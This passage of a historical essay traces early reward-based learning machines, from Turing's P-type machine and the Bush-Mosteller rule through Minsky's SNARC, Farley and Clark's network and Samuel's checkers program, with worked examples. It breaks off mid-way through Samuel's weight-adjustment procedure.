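Turing therefore defined a *pleasure-pain system*, an unorganised machine with one input for pleasure and one for pain. Two expressions describe its state. The *character* corresponds to the settings, which teaching may change. The *situation* is the machine's momentary condition, given that character. Character, situation and input determine the next character and situation, apart from some random variation in the character. Pleasure tends to preserve the character, while pain tends to disrupt it, so that features which had become fixed change or begin to vary at random again.

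The division is partly a convenience. Turing liked to think of a new character as a change in the machine, although he thought it strictly nonsensical to speak of a machine modifying itself.

The teacher applies pain when the machine's behaviour is wrong and pleasure when it is particularly right. Turing hoped that, with suitable signals, the machine's character would converge on the desired one, so that "wrong behaviour will tend to become rare". He thus stated the conclusion of the general argument, in almost the same words, four years before MacKay's lecture. Turing thought his definition was probably too vague to be very helpful, and went on to a particular case he had investigated.

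### The P-type machine

The *P-type* machine has *N* numbered situations. In each one it performs a fixed action and then moves to one of two possible next situations. From situation *s*, alternative 0 leads to the situation whose number is the remainder when 2*s* is divided by *N*, and alternative 1 uses 2*s* + 1 instead (a remainder of 0 stands for situation *N*). In some situations a memory unit or a signal from the teacher determines the alternative. In the others a table entry does, and only these entries can change. Each entry is *uncertain*, *tentative* or *definite*, and the machine follows four rules.

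1. If the entry is uncertain, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random, follows that alternative and records it as a tentative entry.
2. If the entry is tentative or definite, the machine follows the recorded alternative.
3. When pain arrives, every tentative entry in the table becomes uncertain again.
4. When pleasure arrives, every tentative entry becomes definite.

If the machine receives neither a pleasure nor a pain signal, it keeps using the tentative entry. Turing worked the machine by hand, and suggested writing tentative entries in pencil and definite ones in ink.

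Turing's example has five situations, one memory unit and one *sense line*, a wire that the teacher can set to 0 or 1 without causing pleasure or pain.

| Situation | Action | What determines the alternative | Next, if 0 | Next, if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Table entry | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B, and set the memory unit to 1 | Table entry | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | Table entry | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A, and set the memory unit to 0 | Sense line | 3 | 4 |
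| 5 | C | Memory unit | 5 | 1 |

Turing started the machine in situation 3. The next table lists, in order, the situations and actions he recorded, with each choice worked out from the rules.

| Step | Situation | Action | Choice | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | 0, at random | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 1, at random | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | 0, from tentative entry | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1, from tentative entry | 3 |
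| 5 to 7 | 3, 1, 3 | B, A, B | As in steps 3 and 4 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Pain | | | Entries for 1 and 3 become uncertain | |
| 8 | 1 | A | 0, at random | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | B | 0, at random | 4 |
| 10 and 11 | 4 | A | 1, from sense line | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | A | 0, from sense line | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | B | 1, at random | 2 |
| 14 | 2 | B | 0, from tentative entry | 4 |

After two steps the machine is stuck in a cycle, and an observer sees only BABABAB. Two entries keep the cycle going, and changing either would break it. The pain signal cancels both. When the machine draws again, it has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of drawing the same pair and resuming the cycle, so a single pain signal breaks the cycle three times out of four.

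Pain gives the machine no indication of what to do instead. If the record continued with the sense line at 0, the machine would be in another cycle, going through situations 4, 3 and 2 and repeating the actions A, B, B.

A badly timed pleasure signal would do more harm. If the teacher had sent pleasure after step 7, the entries for situations 1 and 3 would have become definite, and the machine would have alternated between A and B forever, because pain cannot cancel a definite entry. In this respect the P-type machine is more rigid than Turing's general definition, which allows pain to unsettle fixed features too. One false approval can therefore have a permanent effect on the P-type machine, whereas a false rejection delayed the earlier machine with four settings by only a few trials.

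### Organising the machine into a computer

Turing's main experiment, also on paper, used a much larger P-type machine, with about 1,000 situations in its table. He aimed to turn it into a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of it. The small memory units were scattered at random through the table, which made this difficult, so he added an external memory. Its main store held 2^32 binary digits, about four billion. The 32 even-numbered squares on a ring of 64 gave the address of one digit in the store. The machine's visible actions included moving round the ring, changing the symbols on it and printing a 0 or 1 in the store. Two sense lines carried the current symbols back to the machine.

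He then organised the machine in four stages.

1. He let it run for a long time under continuous pain while varying three other sense lines. Some thousands of visible actions allowed him to work out which situation the machine was in at any moment.
2. With less pain, he found out which situations depended on the sense lines and, with more difficulty, which depended on the memory units. He had now reconstructed the machine's table.
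3. He worked out which definite entries would give the table he wanted.
4. He let the machine wander through its situations, applying pain when it made a wrong choice and pleasure when it made a right one. He advised pain for irrelevant choices as well, in case the machine got stuck in a ring of irrelevant situations.

The finished machine had a single kind of instruction, made up of four addresses. The machine multiplied the digits at the first two addresses, subtracted the product from 1 and stored the result at the third. This is the same NAND operation that each unit of an A-type machine performs. The fourth address gave the start of the next instruction.

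Turing thought it interesting that he could organise such a machine at all, though he admitted that it started with considerably more organisation than an A-type machine. He called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it differed too much from how one would teach a child.

The first stage relies on a side effect of the rules. Continuous pain cancels every tentative entry, so the machine chooses at random again each time it reaches a situation with a changeable entry, and an observer eventually sees both alternatives. Pain is used here to inspect the machine, regardless of whether its behaviour is good.

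In the last stage, the teacher uses the two signals to write entries he or she has already chosen. Suppose the teacher responds to each random choice as soon as the machine makes it. Only one entry is then tentative at a time, so each signal affects exactly the entry the teacher means. Each draw is right half the time, so an entry takes two signals on average to become definite. Some of these signals are wasted, because after pain the machine draws again from both alternatives, although rejecting one should settle the matter. Ten entries need about 20 signals, although the machine may run for a long time between them. A teacher who could judge only complete tables would have 2^10 = 1,024 to choose from. With a thousand entries, the first method needs about 2,000 signals, while the second has 2^1000 possible tables.

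This saving comes from the teacher knowing the right entries. Turing's experiment shows that two inputs are enough to put a chosen table into a machine without a separate wire to each entry, but not that reward can find a table nobody has chosen beforehand. Turing answered the view that a machine only reflects its maker by comparing the maker to a teacher, but the teacher in this experiment had settled the right response to every situation in advance, as Ware said a programmer must.

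Copeland and Proudfoot judge that Turing's experiments failed as a search for teaching methods, because his method required considerable intelligence in the trainer. An entry in Turing's table can only be 0 or 1, whereas training in later networks changed the strength of each connection by small amounts. In their view, the later networks succeeded because these small changes allowed a smooth approach to the desired behaviour.

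### A teacher that is a program

The teacher held the criterion in this experiment. The P-type machine has rules for how pain and pleasure change its table, but nothing in it marks an output as wanted. It therefore does not satisfy premise 2 of the argument, and neither does the simplest form of MacKay's printer.

Turing expected electronic computers to simulate such machines, and he proposed programming the teacher as well, once someone had decided on definite "teaching policies". A person would let the whole system run for some time, then break in as a kind of "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made. The simulated machine and the programmed teacher together would have a criterion from the start, although a person would still choose the policy and inspect the results.

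Programming the procedure that Turing had used on paper would be pointless, because a program that already held the right entry for every situation could write it directly into the table. A programmed teacher is useful only if it can grade behaviour without being given the entries that produce it.

The five-situation machine is large enough to show how this might work. Suppose the wanted action is C, which never occurs in Turing's record. The sense line stays at 0, and the machine starts in situation 3 with its three entries uncertain. The policy is to send pleasure whenever C occurs and pain whenever ten actions pass without it.

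If every choice were random, C would make up one action in eight over a long run. Under the policy, the machine performs C within its first ten actions with probability 3/8, and after each pain signal it has at least the same chance again. The first C makes the entry for situation 2 definite, and this is the only situation that leads to C. If the machine then fails to get back to situation 2, pain cancels whichever tentative entry is keeping it away. Eventually the machine settles permanently into performing C at every third or every fourth action.

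The wanted action has become at least twice as frequent, and the policy uses no information about the machine's internal workings. But it makes a cycle with C at every fourth action permanent as readily as one with C at every third, so it does not select for the best behaviour. It also depends on a well-chosen waiting time. Ten actions are enough here because no useful cycle is longer than four, but a teacher facing a thousand situations might not know how long to wait.

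Turing made a start on methods closer to ordinary education but found the work by hand "altogether too laborious". He had hoped to see old routines become part of new ones, but he could not run experiments large enough to observe this. A machine that had learned to add, for example, might later learn to multiply by repeated addition, using the same situations it had used for adding. The homeostat could not build on its earlier successes in this way.

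Turing also hoped that P-type machines would pick up irregular habits, like the irregular verbs of a language. He thought only very painstaking work could confirm this, so programmed teaching would not help. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, he had turned to modelling biological growth by the time he had a working computer at Manchester.

### The child machine

Turing (1950) brought the idea to the public in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophical journal *Mind*. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be simpler than writing one to simulate an adult's. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. A person therefore supplies both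 the criterion for choosing a child machine and the rewards and punishments for teaching it.

Turing also changed the rule for these signals. A punishment should make the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward should make the events that led up to it more likely to recur. In the P-type machine, a signal affects every tentative entry, however long ago the machine made it. The later rule limits the effect to recent events and uses probabilities instead of fixed entries. Turing stated it as a design requirement, but the paper does not give a mechanism that meets it. He added that the definitions do not require the machine to have feelings.

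Turing now also argued that if the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Teaching a table with a thousand two-way entries would then take at least a thousand signals. He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, like the sense lines of 1948. Rewards and punishments could teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and the orders could then carry most of the instruction.

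Turing reported that he had taught one such child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot identify this machine as a P-type, and Turing's reservation fits his 1948 procedure. He also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is happening inside it, whereas the teacher in the 1948 procedure began by reconstructing the machine's whole table.

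### Rouly's simulated mice

About fifty years later, Ovi Chris Rouly built P-type machines that learned without a human teacher. In *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, he describes a program from 2000 in which a simulated mouse had to find food in an enclosure with four feeding stations, only one active at a time. The mouse could smell food but not see it. The program counted a reduction in hunger as pleasure, so the criterion was part of the system from the start.

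Rouly also left out the memory units and had his machine choose its behaviour from a prepared library of actions suited to a mouse. It stored whole sequences of actions that ended in pleasure and discarded those that led to pain.

Rouly ran 255 mice with the P-type machine and 255 that had the same sense of smell but could not learn. None of the mice that could not learn survived. Most of the learning mice failed too, and several did marginally well. Three lived so long that Rouly had to stop them at around 20,000 movements, compared with an average of 2,870 for the learning group. When he examined their stored tables, he found that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

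Rouly argued that the three could not have survived by luck, because their lifetimes were more than six standard deviations above the average. That test is unreliable when most lifetimes are short and a few are very long. Comparing the two groups gives weaker evidence, because if learning made no difference and three of the 510 mice survived, all three would be in the learning group about one time in eight. The marginal successes add some support, but Rouly gives no exact count of them.

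He also built a robot rodent that had to find its own charging station, and later a maze of simulated predators and prey, each with four P-type machines for four different needs. He reports that both worked but gives no comparable figures. Rouly considers the P-type little more than a hill-climber, a device that makes small changes and keeps those that raise a score. That description fits his mice better than Turing's original machine, because the smell of food grows stronger as a mouse approaches, while Turing's machine gets no sign that it is getting closer to a reward.

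## Networks in which reward makes a response more likely

The homeostat and Turing's P-type machine either keep a setting or discard it, so a single wrong decision can do a lot of harm. In the early 1950s, several people worked on a more gradual method, in which each result slightly changes the probability of a response.

### The Bush and Mosteller rule

The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller supplied a formula, though they wanted to describe animals and people, not to build a machine. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, treat learning as a series of trials. On each trial one of two alternatives occurs, and events such as a reward change the probabilities by a linear transformation. If *p* is the probability of a response that has just earned a reward, the simplest such change is

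*p*′ = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*),

where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − *p* is the distance that separates the response from certainty, and each reward covers a fraction *a* of it.

Suppose a learner has four equally likely responses, *a* is 0.2, and the same response earns a reward four times in a row.

| Reward | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.40 |
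| Second | 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.48 | 0.616 |
| Fourth | 0.616 + 0.2 × 0.384 | 0.693 |

If each of the other responses loses a fifth of its probability with each reward, the total stays at 1. After *n* rewards the probability is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting value. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the learner always has some chance of trying something else. A similar rule, *p*′ = *p* − *bp*, can weaken a response that fails. With *b* = 0.2, one failure after the third reward would lower the probability from 0.616 to 0.493.

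Setting *a* = 1 gives the older kind of machine, because a single reward then makes the response certain. In *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (1952), the mathematician Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation considered nearly this case, a learner that never changes its choice after a reward. Under that assumption, one contrary trial, even one caused by a clerical error, would make the whole record impossible, so he added a small probability of changing anyway. He also suspected that organisms change their choice after a reward because they keep looking for signs that their surroundings are different. A machine in a changing environment would have the same reason not to let any response become certain.

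Gradual change also makes the learner less vulnerable to a criterion that sometimes fails to reward a good response. Suppose only one of the four responses is good, and the probabilities stay the same when no reward is given. If the criterion misses one good response in ten, the machine learns about a tenth more slowly but loses nothing it has learned. At the same error rate, the earlier machine with four settings kept using bad settings in 23% of its trials indefinitely. Rewards for bad responses are more dangerous. Each one reduces the good response's probability by a fifth, and an unlucky run of them can make the good response so rare that it is hardly ever rewarded.

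Nor does the rule always lead to the best behaviour. Take two levers, exactly one of which pays on each trial, the left one 75% of the time. When the learner pulls the right lever and gets nothing, it can infer that the left would have paid. Let it shift toward whichever lever was the paying one, by the same fraction *a* in both directions. If *p* is its probability of pulling the left lever, the average change per trial is

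0.75 × *a*(1 − *p*) − 0.25 × *ap* = *a*(0.75 − *p*).

The changes balance when *p* is 0.75. The learner then wins 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of its trials, more than the 50% it would win by guessing. But a learner that always pulled the left lever would win 75%. Reward has made the wanted result more frequent, as expected from the general argument, but not as frequent as it could be.

Bush and Mosteller applied their model to rats rewarded in a T-shaped maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, people learning verbal material and people choosing between two alternatives. These applications estimated the model's constants from the same behaviour the model was meant to describe, so they are evidence about how animals and people learn and only indirectly about machines. Flood wanted a stricter test. He thought of the constants as properties of the organism, like mass or hardness, and hoped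 to find the same values in quite different experiments. But he conceded that one could never reject the model, because even if the constants varied, some function of them might stay the same.

### MacKay's automaton

Donald MacKay's imaginary printer, with its 5,000 keys and its signals for sense and nonsense, was an automaton whose responses would evolve with success. The Bush and Mosteller rule illustrates how this might work. Suppose that after any two preceding words, each of the 5,000 possible next words starts with a probability of 0.0002. If *a* is 0.2, one signal of success raises the chosen word's probability to about 0.2, a thousand times its earlier value. The printer would then choose that word a fifth of the time after the same two words, even if the first success was luck. If *a* is 0.01, the probability rises only to about 0.01, which keeps the alternatives more likely but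 means that learning requires many more signals.

Another difficulty is that MacKay's signal applies to a whole sequence of words. A sentence with one absurd word may contain eight or nine sensible steps, and a failure signal makes all of them less probable. The sensible steps can recover if they appear in good sentences more often than the absurd ones do, so that the errors average out over many sentences. But there would be very few good sentences at the start, because words drawn at random hardly ever make sense. MacKay did not build the printer, so he had no results to show whether the averaging would work.

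### Minsky's machine of 1951

Before he wrote his 1954 thesis on reinforcement, Marvin Minsky had the idea for an electronic network that could learn to run mazes. He was a graduate student at Princeton at the time. The Harvard psychologist George Miller got a couple of thousand dollars for it from the Office of Naval Research, and in the summer of 1951 Minsky and a fellow student, Dean Edmonds, built it at Harvard. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. It had about 300 vacuum tubes, along with many motors and clutches driven by a surplus gyropilot from a B-24 bomber.

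In *Machine, Learning, 1951*, Akst describes a machine about the size of a grand piano, with 40 artificial neurons mounted in racks and wired together through a plugboard. Each neuron had two kinds of memory, and a reward affected both.

1. A signal arrives at the neuron. The position of a potentiometer, a sort of volume knob, sets the probability that the neuron passes the signal on.
2. If the neuron does pass it on, a capacitor stores a charge. According to Machine Learning Times, the charge lasted for a few seconds.
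3. A person or an automatic circuit sends a reward. The machine turns up the knobs of the neurons that have just fired.

The next time a signal reached one of those neurons, it was more likely to get through. The capacitor thus did what Turing had proposed in 1950, which was to have a reward affect the events shortly before it. The method was crude, because a reward raised this probability for every neuron that had fired in the last few seconds, whether or not it had helped, but not for neurons that had contributed earlier. The title of a Harvard report of January 1952, listed in History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine*, includes the phrase "Probability Model of Reinforcement", which puts the machine in the same family as the work of Bush and Mosteller.

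The "rat" in the maze was a point of activity in the network, which an observer could follow on a panel of lights. It began by moving at random, and the machine reinforced correct choices on the way to a chosen end point. Minsky and Edmonds found that an accident of the design let them put in two or three rats at once. If one found a good path, the others tended to follow it, presumably because they used the same knobs.

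Minsky thought the random wiring made SNARC hard to break. Something was usually wrong somewhere among its many tubes and thousands of soldered joints, and he doubted that its builders had ever fixed every fault, but it still worked. Most of what is known about how well it worked comes from his recollections, which give no counts of trials or mistakes. SNARC is therefore good evidence that the mechanism could be built, but much weaker evidence of how fast or reliably it learned.

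Minsky was not satisfied with the machine, because it behaved more or less randomly until a reward came and could never form a plan. In his thesis, he worked on a network with a second memory, which would record after each response what the stimulus had been. In a new situation, such a network could look up the likely result of a response before making it, and choose differently if the associations were unpleasant. Some of the trial and error would then take place in memory. He had hoped that a big enough network, with enough loops, might develop this foresight by luck, without further design. He came to think that this was either a bad idea or one that needed thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that by the end of the thesis, about 1954, he had been converted to developing systems for symbolic reasoning.

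He had also decided against simulating his network on a computer, because the machines he knew had between about a hundred and a thousand memory registers, which he thought were too few for any interesting learning. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark tried the simulation on the Memory Test Computer at Lincoln Laboratory, which had 4,096 registers.

### Farley and Clark's simulated network

Farley and Clark first reported their work in September 1954, in "Simulation of Self-Organizing Systems by Digital Computer". This account follows the summary they published the next year in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference*. Their system started in a random condition and organized itself until it could tell two input patterns apart.

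The network consists of elements that resemble simplified nerve cells. Each element fires when its excitation rises above a threshold, and shortly afterwards it sends an impulse to every element it is connected to. The impulse adds the connection's *weight* to the receiving element's excitation, which then fades. Suppose an element has a threshold of 10 and two incoming connections with weights of 6 and 7. Neither impulse can fire it alone. If both arrive together, it fires, but if the first has faded from 6 to 2 before the second arrives, the total is only 9 and it does not fire. An element that has just fired cannot fire again at once, because its threshold rises too high to reach and takes time to come down.

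The program made each possible connection with a probability of 0.75. It used some elements for input and others for output, and split both groups in half. The first input pattern excited every element in one half of the input group at a fixed interval, and the second pattern did the same to the other half. The output was the number of elements firing in one half of the output group minus the number firing in the other. Farley and Clark wanted the first pattern to drive this output in the negative direction and the second to drive it in the positive direction.

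They arranged the training so that the network had to steer its own output back to zero.

1. The program forces the output away from zero, say to the positive side.
2. Since the output is positive, the program automatically applies the first input pattern, which ought to drive it back down.
3. At each instant the modifier, the part of the program that alters the weights, checks whether the output has moved in the wanted direction.
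4. If it has, the modifier adds one unit to every weight that has just helped to fire an element. If the output has moved the wrong way, it subtracts one. Weights stay between 0 and 15.
5. When the output gets back to zero, the program forces it to the other side and the second pattern takes over.

At first the output drifted back slowly, but it returned faster as training went on, until there was almost no delay. The steering connections started out random, and the modifier adjusted them until they brought the output back. The modifier thus supplied the second feedback path that the light-chasing machine of 1943 had lacked.

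Farley and Clark stressed that the modifier uses no detailed information about the network's internal activity, so it must raise some weights that have done harm and lower some that have helped. They relied on "statistical cooperation", their term for good changes outweighing bad ones in the long run. A small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose that when a certain weight takes part in a firing, the output moves the right way 55% of the time and the wrong way 45% of the time. The weight then goes up slightly more often than down, and over a long run it spends about 83% of its time in the upper half of its scale, between 8 and 15.

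A network of 16 elements has about 180 connections if no element connects to itself. If each connection's weight can take 16 values, there are more than 10^216 combinations, compared with the homeostat's 390,625. Yet training took about five minutes, or some 3,000 steps of simulated time. It was this fast because the program changed many weights at each step and kept most of what earlier steps had achieved, whereas the homeostat would have discarded a unit's values and drawn new ones. Many different combinations of weights must also have been good enough.

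The weights never have to come to rest. Ashby's theorem requires a wanted verdict to leave the setting unchanged, whereas in this system success alters the weights too. A trained network could therefore drift while the modifier was on, and Clark and Farley turned it off before they tested how a network classified patterns. They also made two additions that helped the network to learn. One adjusted all the thresholds together to control the level of activity. The other added random noise, which broke up repeating cycles of firing that might otherwise have stalled the modifier. (Turing's five-situation machine got stuck in the same way and needed pain to get out.)

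Of the systems so far, this one best fits the argument in the first section. The criterion was in the program from the start, and the weights were the settings it adjusted. Wanted outputs became more frequent, although nobody had told the program which weights to change. Some networks failed to learn, which Clark and Farley attributed to unlucky initial connections. They did not give a failure rate for the original experiments.

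### Patterns that never earned a reward

A network that works only with two exact patterns is of limited use, because, as Clark and Farley pointed out, the same image will rarely fall twice on exactly the same cells of a retina. In 1955 they therefore ran two new experiments on networks with eight input and eight output elements. The two training patterns were 11110000 and 00001111, where each 1 stands for an excited input.

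In the first experiment, each time the program presented a pattern, it reversed each digit with a probability that ranged from about 0.06 to 0.25 in different runs. At 0.25, the network received an undamaged pattern only about one time in ten, and on average two of the eight digits were wrong. The networks still learned in most of the roughly half a dozen runs, though one or two failed while Clark and Farley watched. In the run they illustrate, they left the modifier off for the first two trials, for comparison, and the output began to improve once they switched it on.

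In the second experiment, Clark and Farley tested how a trained network responded to patterns it had never met. They trained networks on the two exact patterns, turned off the modifier and presented all 256 possible patterns in turn. They expected a network to classify each pattern by which half had more 1s, so that it would treat 11010001, for instance, like 11110000. Of the 256 patterns, 186 have more 1s in one half than in the other. The following results, based on their tables, count only these 186.

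| Network | Agreed with the majority | Went against it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical untrained network | 47 | 58 | 81 |
| First trained network | 96 | 16 | 74 |
| Second trained network | 78 | 19 | 89 |
| Third trained network | 96 | 27 | 63 |
| Vote of the three trained networks | 92 | 8 | 86 |

When the untrained network's response was not neutral, it matched the majority less than half the time. The trained networks' non-neutral responses matched it between 78% and 86% of the time, but these networks were neutral on a third to a half of the patterns. Clark and Farley called the vote a definite improvement. It cut the number of wrong answers to eight, but it did not produce more right answers than the better networks had given alone, because on many patterns the vote was neutral or all three networks disagreed. Clark and Farley expected larger networks to do better, because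 the majorities are small with only four inputs in each half.

The modifier's criterion covered only the two training patterns, so a network's response to the other 254 depended on how training had changed its connections. Broadly, training had linked each half of the input to the matching half of the output, so the network responded to a new pattern according to which half of the input held most of its 1s. Clark and Farley recognised that a system's rule for treating new cases could in principle be arbitrary. They presumed that animals have the rules they do because those rules help them survive. A machine's wanted outputs will become more likely in new cases only if it generalises as its users want, whether by chance or by design.

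They also described what a larger network of the same kind might do. A rat that has learned to tell a vertical rectangle from a horizontal one can also tell a vertical row of dots from a horizontal row without further training. They argued that a network with a retina-like grid of inputs should be able to do the same if something first centred the image, because most of the dots would fall inside the matching rectangle. Training with noisy patterns might also let the network recognise a figure that had moved or turned slightly. They did not test either prediction, and they were careful not to claim that the rat works by the same mechanism.

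### The discussion in Los Angeles

Clark and Farley presented these results in March 1955, in the session on learning machines that Willis Ware chaired. Ware thought "learning machines" was perhaps a misnomer, since it is the program that learns. He ranked the session's papers by complexity, with the network at the bottom, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen's work on recognizing shapes next, and Allen Newell's plan for a chess machine at the top. He compared the network to the way nerve nets first organized themselves at the start of evolution.

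Walter Pitts, commenting as a neurophysiologist, objected that Clark and Farley had made every connection in their network equally likely, which he called their "Laplacian indifference". He said that real nerve tissue is random only within limits, because a cell of one type in one layer is likely to connect to nearby cells of certain other types. He expected some randomness because the chromosomes could not carry a complete wiring diagram for ten billion neurons, an argument close to one Turing had made in 1948. Pitts urged Clark and Farley to copy the statistics of real tissue, train many networks, and look for what the trained ones had in common. Physiologists might then know what to look for in a brain that had learned something. The comparison would also have helped explain Clark and Farley's own results, since they had shown that training worked without examining which changes in the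 weights were responsible.

The other commentator was George Miller, who had found the money for Minsky's machine. He had no patience with arguments about whether a computer deserves descriptions like "stubborn" or "intelligent", because the outcome would not change how engineers design machines. He was far more interested in how an organism or a machine carries out a function, such as learning a skill or recognising an object. He thought such machines were valuable to psychology because building one exposes a theory that cannot work. For example, many psychologists had supposed that people recognise an object by comparing it with a stored trace of everything they have ever seen. Anyone who tries to build a machine that works this way finds that it cannot store so much or make so many comparisons in the time available.

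### Reward and correct answers

Miller correctly described Clark and Farley's network as a machine that learns by being rewarded. But their task blurs the difference between grading the machine's response with a reward and giving the machine the correct response, whatever it did. This distinction later became important. Bull calls the second method supervised learning and defines it as learning in which the correct response is known when the machine changes itself.

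The Bush and Mosteller rule shows how much difference this can make. Suppose one response is correct, a reward raises its probability from *p* to *p* + *a*(1 − *p*), and a failure changes nothing. The learner gains only on trials when it happens to make the correct response, so its average gain per trial is

*p* × *a*(1 − *p*).

If a teacher names the correct response every time, the learner can make the full change *a*(1 − *p*) on every trial. At the start, it gains four times as fast as a learner that learns only from reward if there are four equally likely responses, and it would gain 5,000 times as fast in MacKay's printer, where only one of 5,000 equally likely words is correct. Lowering the probability of wrong responses helps the rewarded learner less as the number of alternatives grows, because each wrong response rules out only one of them.

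The output of Clark and Farley's network could move in only two directions, so an unfavourable verdict also showed which way it should have gone. Their program had this information from the start, because they had decided the right direction for each pattern in advance. But it lacked the right value for any of the weights, which cannot be determined just by knowing the correct output. Minsky and Selfridge later examined this problem, among other difficulties of training.

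Work on pattern recognition moved network research toward training with correct answers. Anyone who can read can label a thousand printed letters, so there is no reason to make a machine guess the labels. In the best-known training method for Frank Rosenblatt's networks of the late 1950s, a teacher compares the network's answer with the right one, and the weights change only when the two differ. For such tasks, the designer does not have to foresee every situation, as Ware thought a programmer must, but someone still has to supply the answers for the training cases.

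In *The Chess Machine*, Newell thought it extremely doubtful that "win, lose, or draw" gave a machine enough information to learn anything in the time available. A single game involves too much behaviour to judge by its result alone. He proposed that the machine set itself intermediate goals during play, such as an attack on a particular piece. When it achieved a goal, it would reinforce the rules that had suggested the steps toward it, and when it failed, it would inhibit them. It would do this whether it won or lost the game, so it could learn from many results in each game.

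Newell had only a design, and he admitted that its mechanisms were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. If they did, the machine would get better at reaching its intermediate goals, but it would win more games only if those goals were worth reaching.

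## Samuel's checkers program, which revised its own scoring of positions

Newell doubted that a machine could learn much just from whether it won, lost or drew. In 1955, the year Newell presented his design, Arthur Samuel of IBM completed his first checkers program that could learn, and it appeared on television the following February. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described a later version that corrected its scoring during a game, without waiting for the result, by comparing its estimate of a position with a better-informed estimate one turn later.

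Samuel had little hope for random networks as practical devices. Someone had compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm, and Samuel pointed out that even the worm's nervous system is highly organised compared with networks like Farley and Clark's. He preferred to build a system that could learn only certain specific things. It would need new programming for each task, but the computers of the day could run it.

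### How the program chose a move

A complete search of checkers was out of the question. Samuel estimated that it would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead instead, and gave each position it reached there a score. The score was a weighted sum,

*V* = *w*₀*P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆.

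Here *P* is the piece advantage, the machine's lead in men and kings, with two kings worth three men. Each *f* is a *feature*, a number that compares the two sides in some other respect, such as how many squares they can move to. The weights *w* determine how much each feature counts.

For example, suppose the score uses only piece advantage *P* with a weight of 10, mobility *M* with a weight of 2 and control of the centre *C* with a weight of 1. The machine has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each.

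| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | *P* | *M* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 + 2 + 0 = 12 |
| A | Second | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 − 4 + 1 = −3 |
| B | First | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 |
| B | Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |

The best position scores 12, but the machine can reach it only if the opponent cooperates. After move A, a sensible opponent will choose the reply that leaves the machine with −3. After move B, the opponent's strongest reply still leaves the machine with 2. The machine therefore plays B, and 2 becomes the *backed-up score* of its current position. This procedure, called minimax, assumes that the opponent judges positions by the machine's weights.

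Samuel's program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It searched further along any line where a capture was pending, up to 20 moves. It usually had about 30 seconds for each move. Samuel thought it played "a fairly interesting game" even without any learning.

### Storing positions with their scores

In the simpler kind of learning, which Samuel called rote learning, the program saved positions from its games with their backed-up scores. Suppose it always searches three moves ahead. If a saved position turns up at the end of a later search, the program uses the saved score instead of calculating a new one. That score already reflects three further moves, so the search effectively reaches six. The program then saves the new result, which may extend a search in a later game to nine.

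The program could also fail to finish a game it was winning, because its stored scores didn't distinguish a near win from a distant one. Two kings nearly always beat one, so in such an ending every move led to a position stored as a win, and the program could waste time indefinitely. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly each time the program carried it back a move, so that nearer wins and more distant losses scored higher. He called this a "sense of direction" and blamed several early failures on the lack of it.

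To save space, the program also deleted stored positions that reached a maximum age. A position's age went up by one about every 20 moves and fell by half whenever the program used the position.

By 1959 the memory tape held about 53,000 positions from self-play, published games and games against people, some of them checkers masters. The program had learned to play a very good opening and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million.

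With this memory, the program could adapt to one situation without losing what it had learned about another, which the homeostat could not do. But a stored score helped only if the same position, or an equivalent one, came up again.

### Adjusting the weights

To improve in positions it had never seen, the program had to change its weights, but nobody knew the true value of a position. Samuel used look-ahead instead. A score backed up from several moves ahead is usually more reliable than one computed directly from the board, even with the same weights, because some of the threats have been carried out by then. He therefore tried to make the direct score agree with the look-ahead score. If they agreed perfectly, scoring the board directly would be as good as searching to the end of the game.

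The program made the comparison at each of its turns.

1. It computes the direct score of the current position and saves it.
2. At its next turn, it looks ahead and finds the backed-up score of the new position.
3. It subtracts the saved score from the backed-up score. Samuel called the difference *delta*.
4. If delta is positive, the earlier score was presumably too low. Features that contributed positively to it should count for more, and features that contributed negatively should count for less. If delta is negative, the reverse applies.

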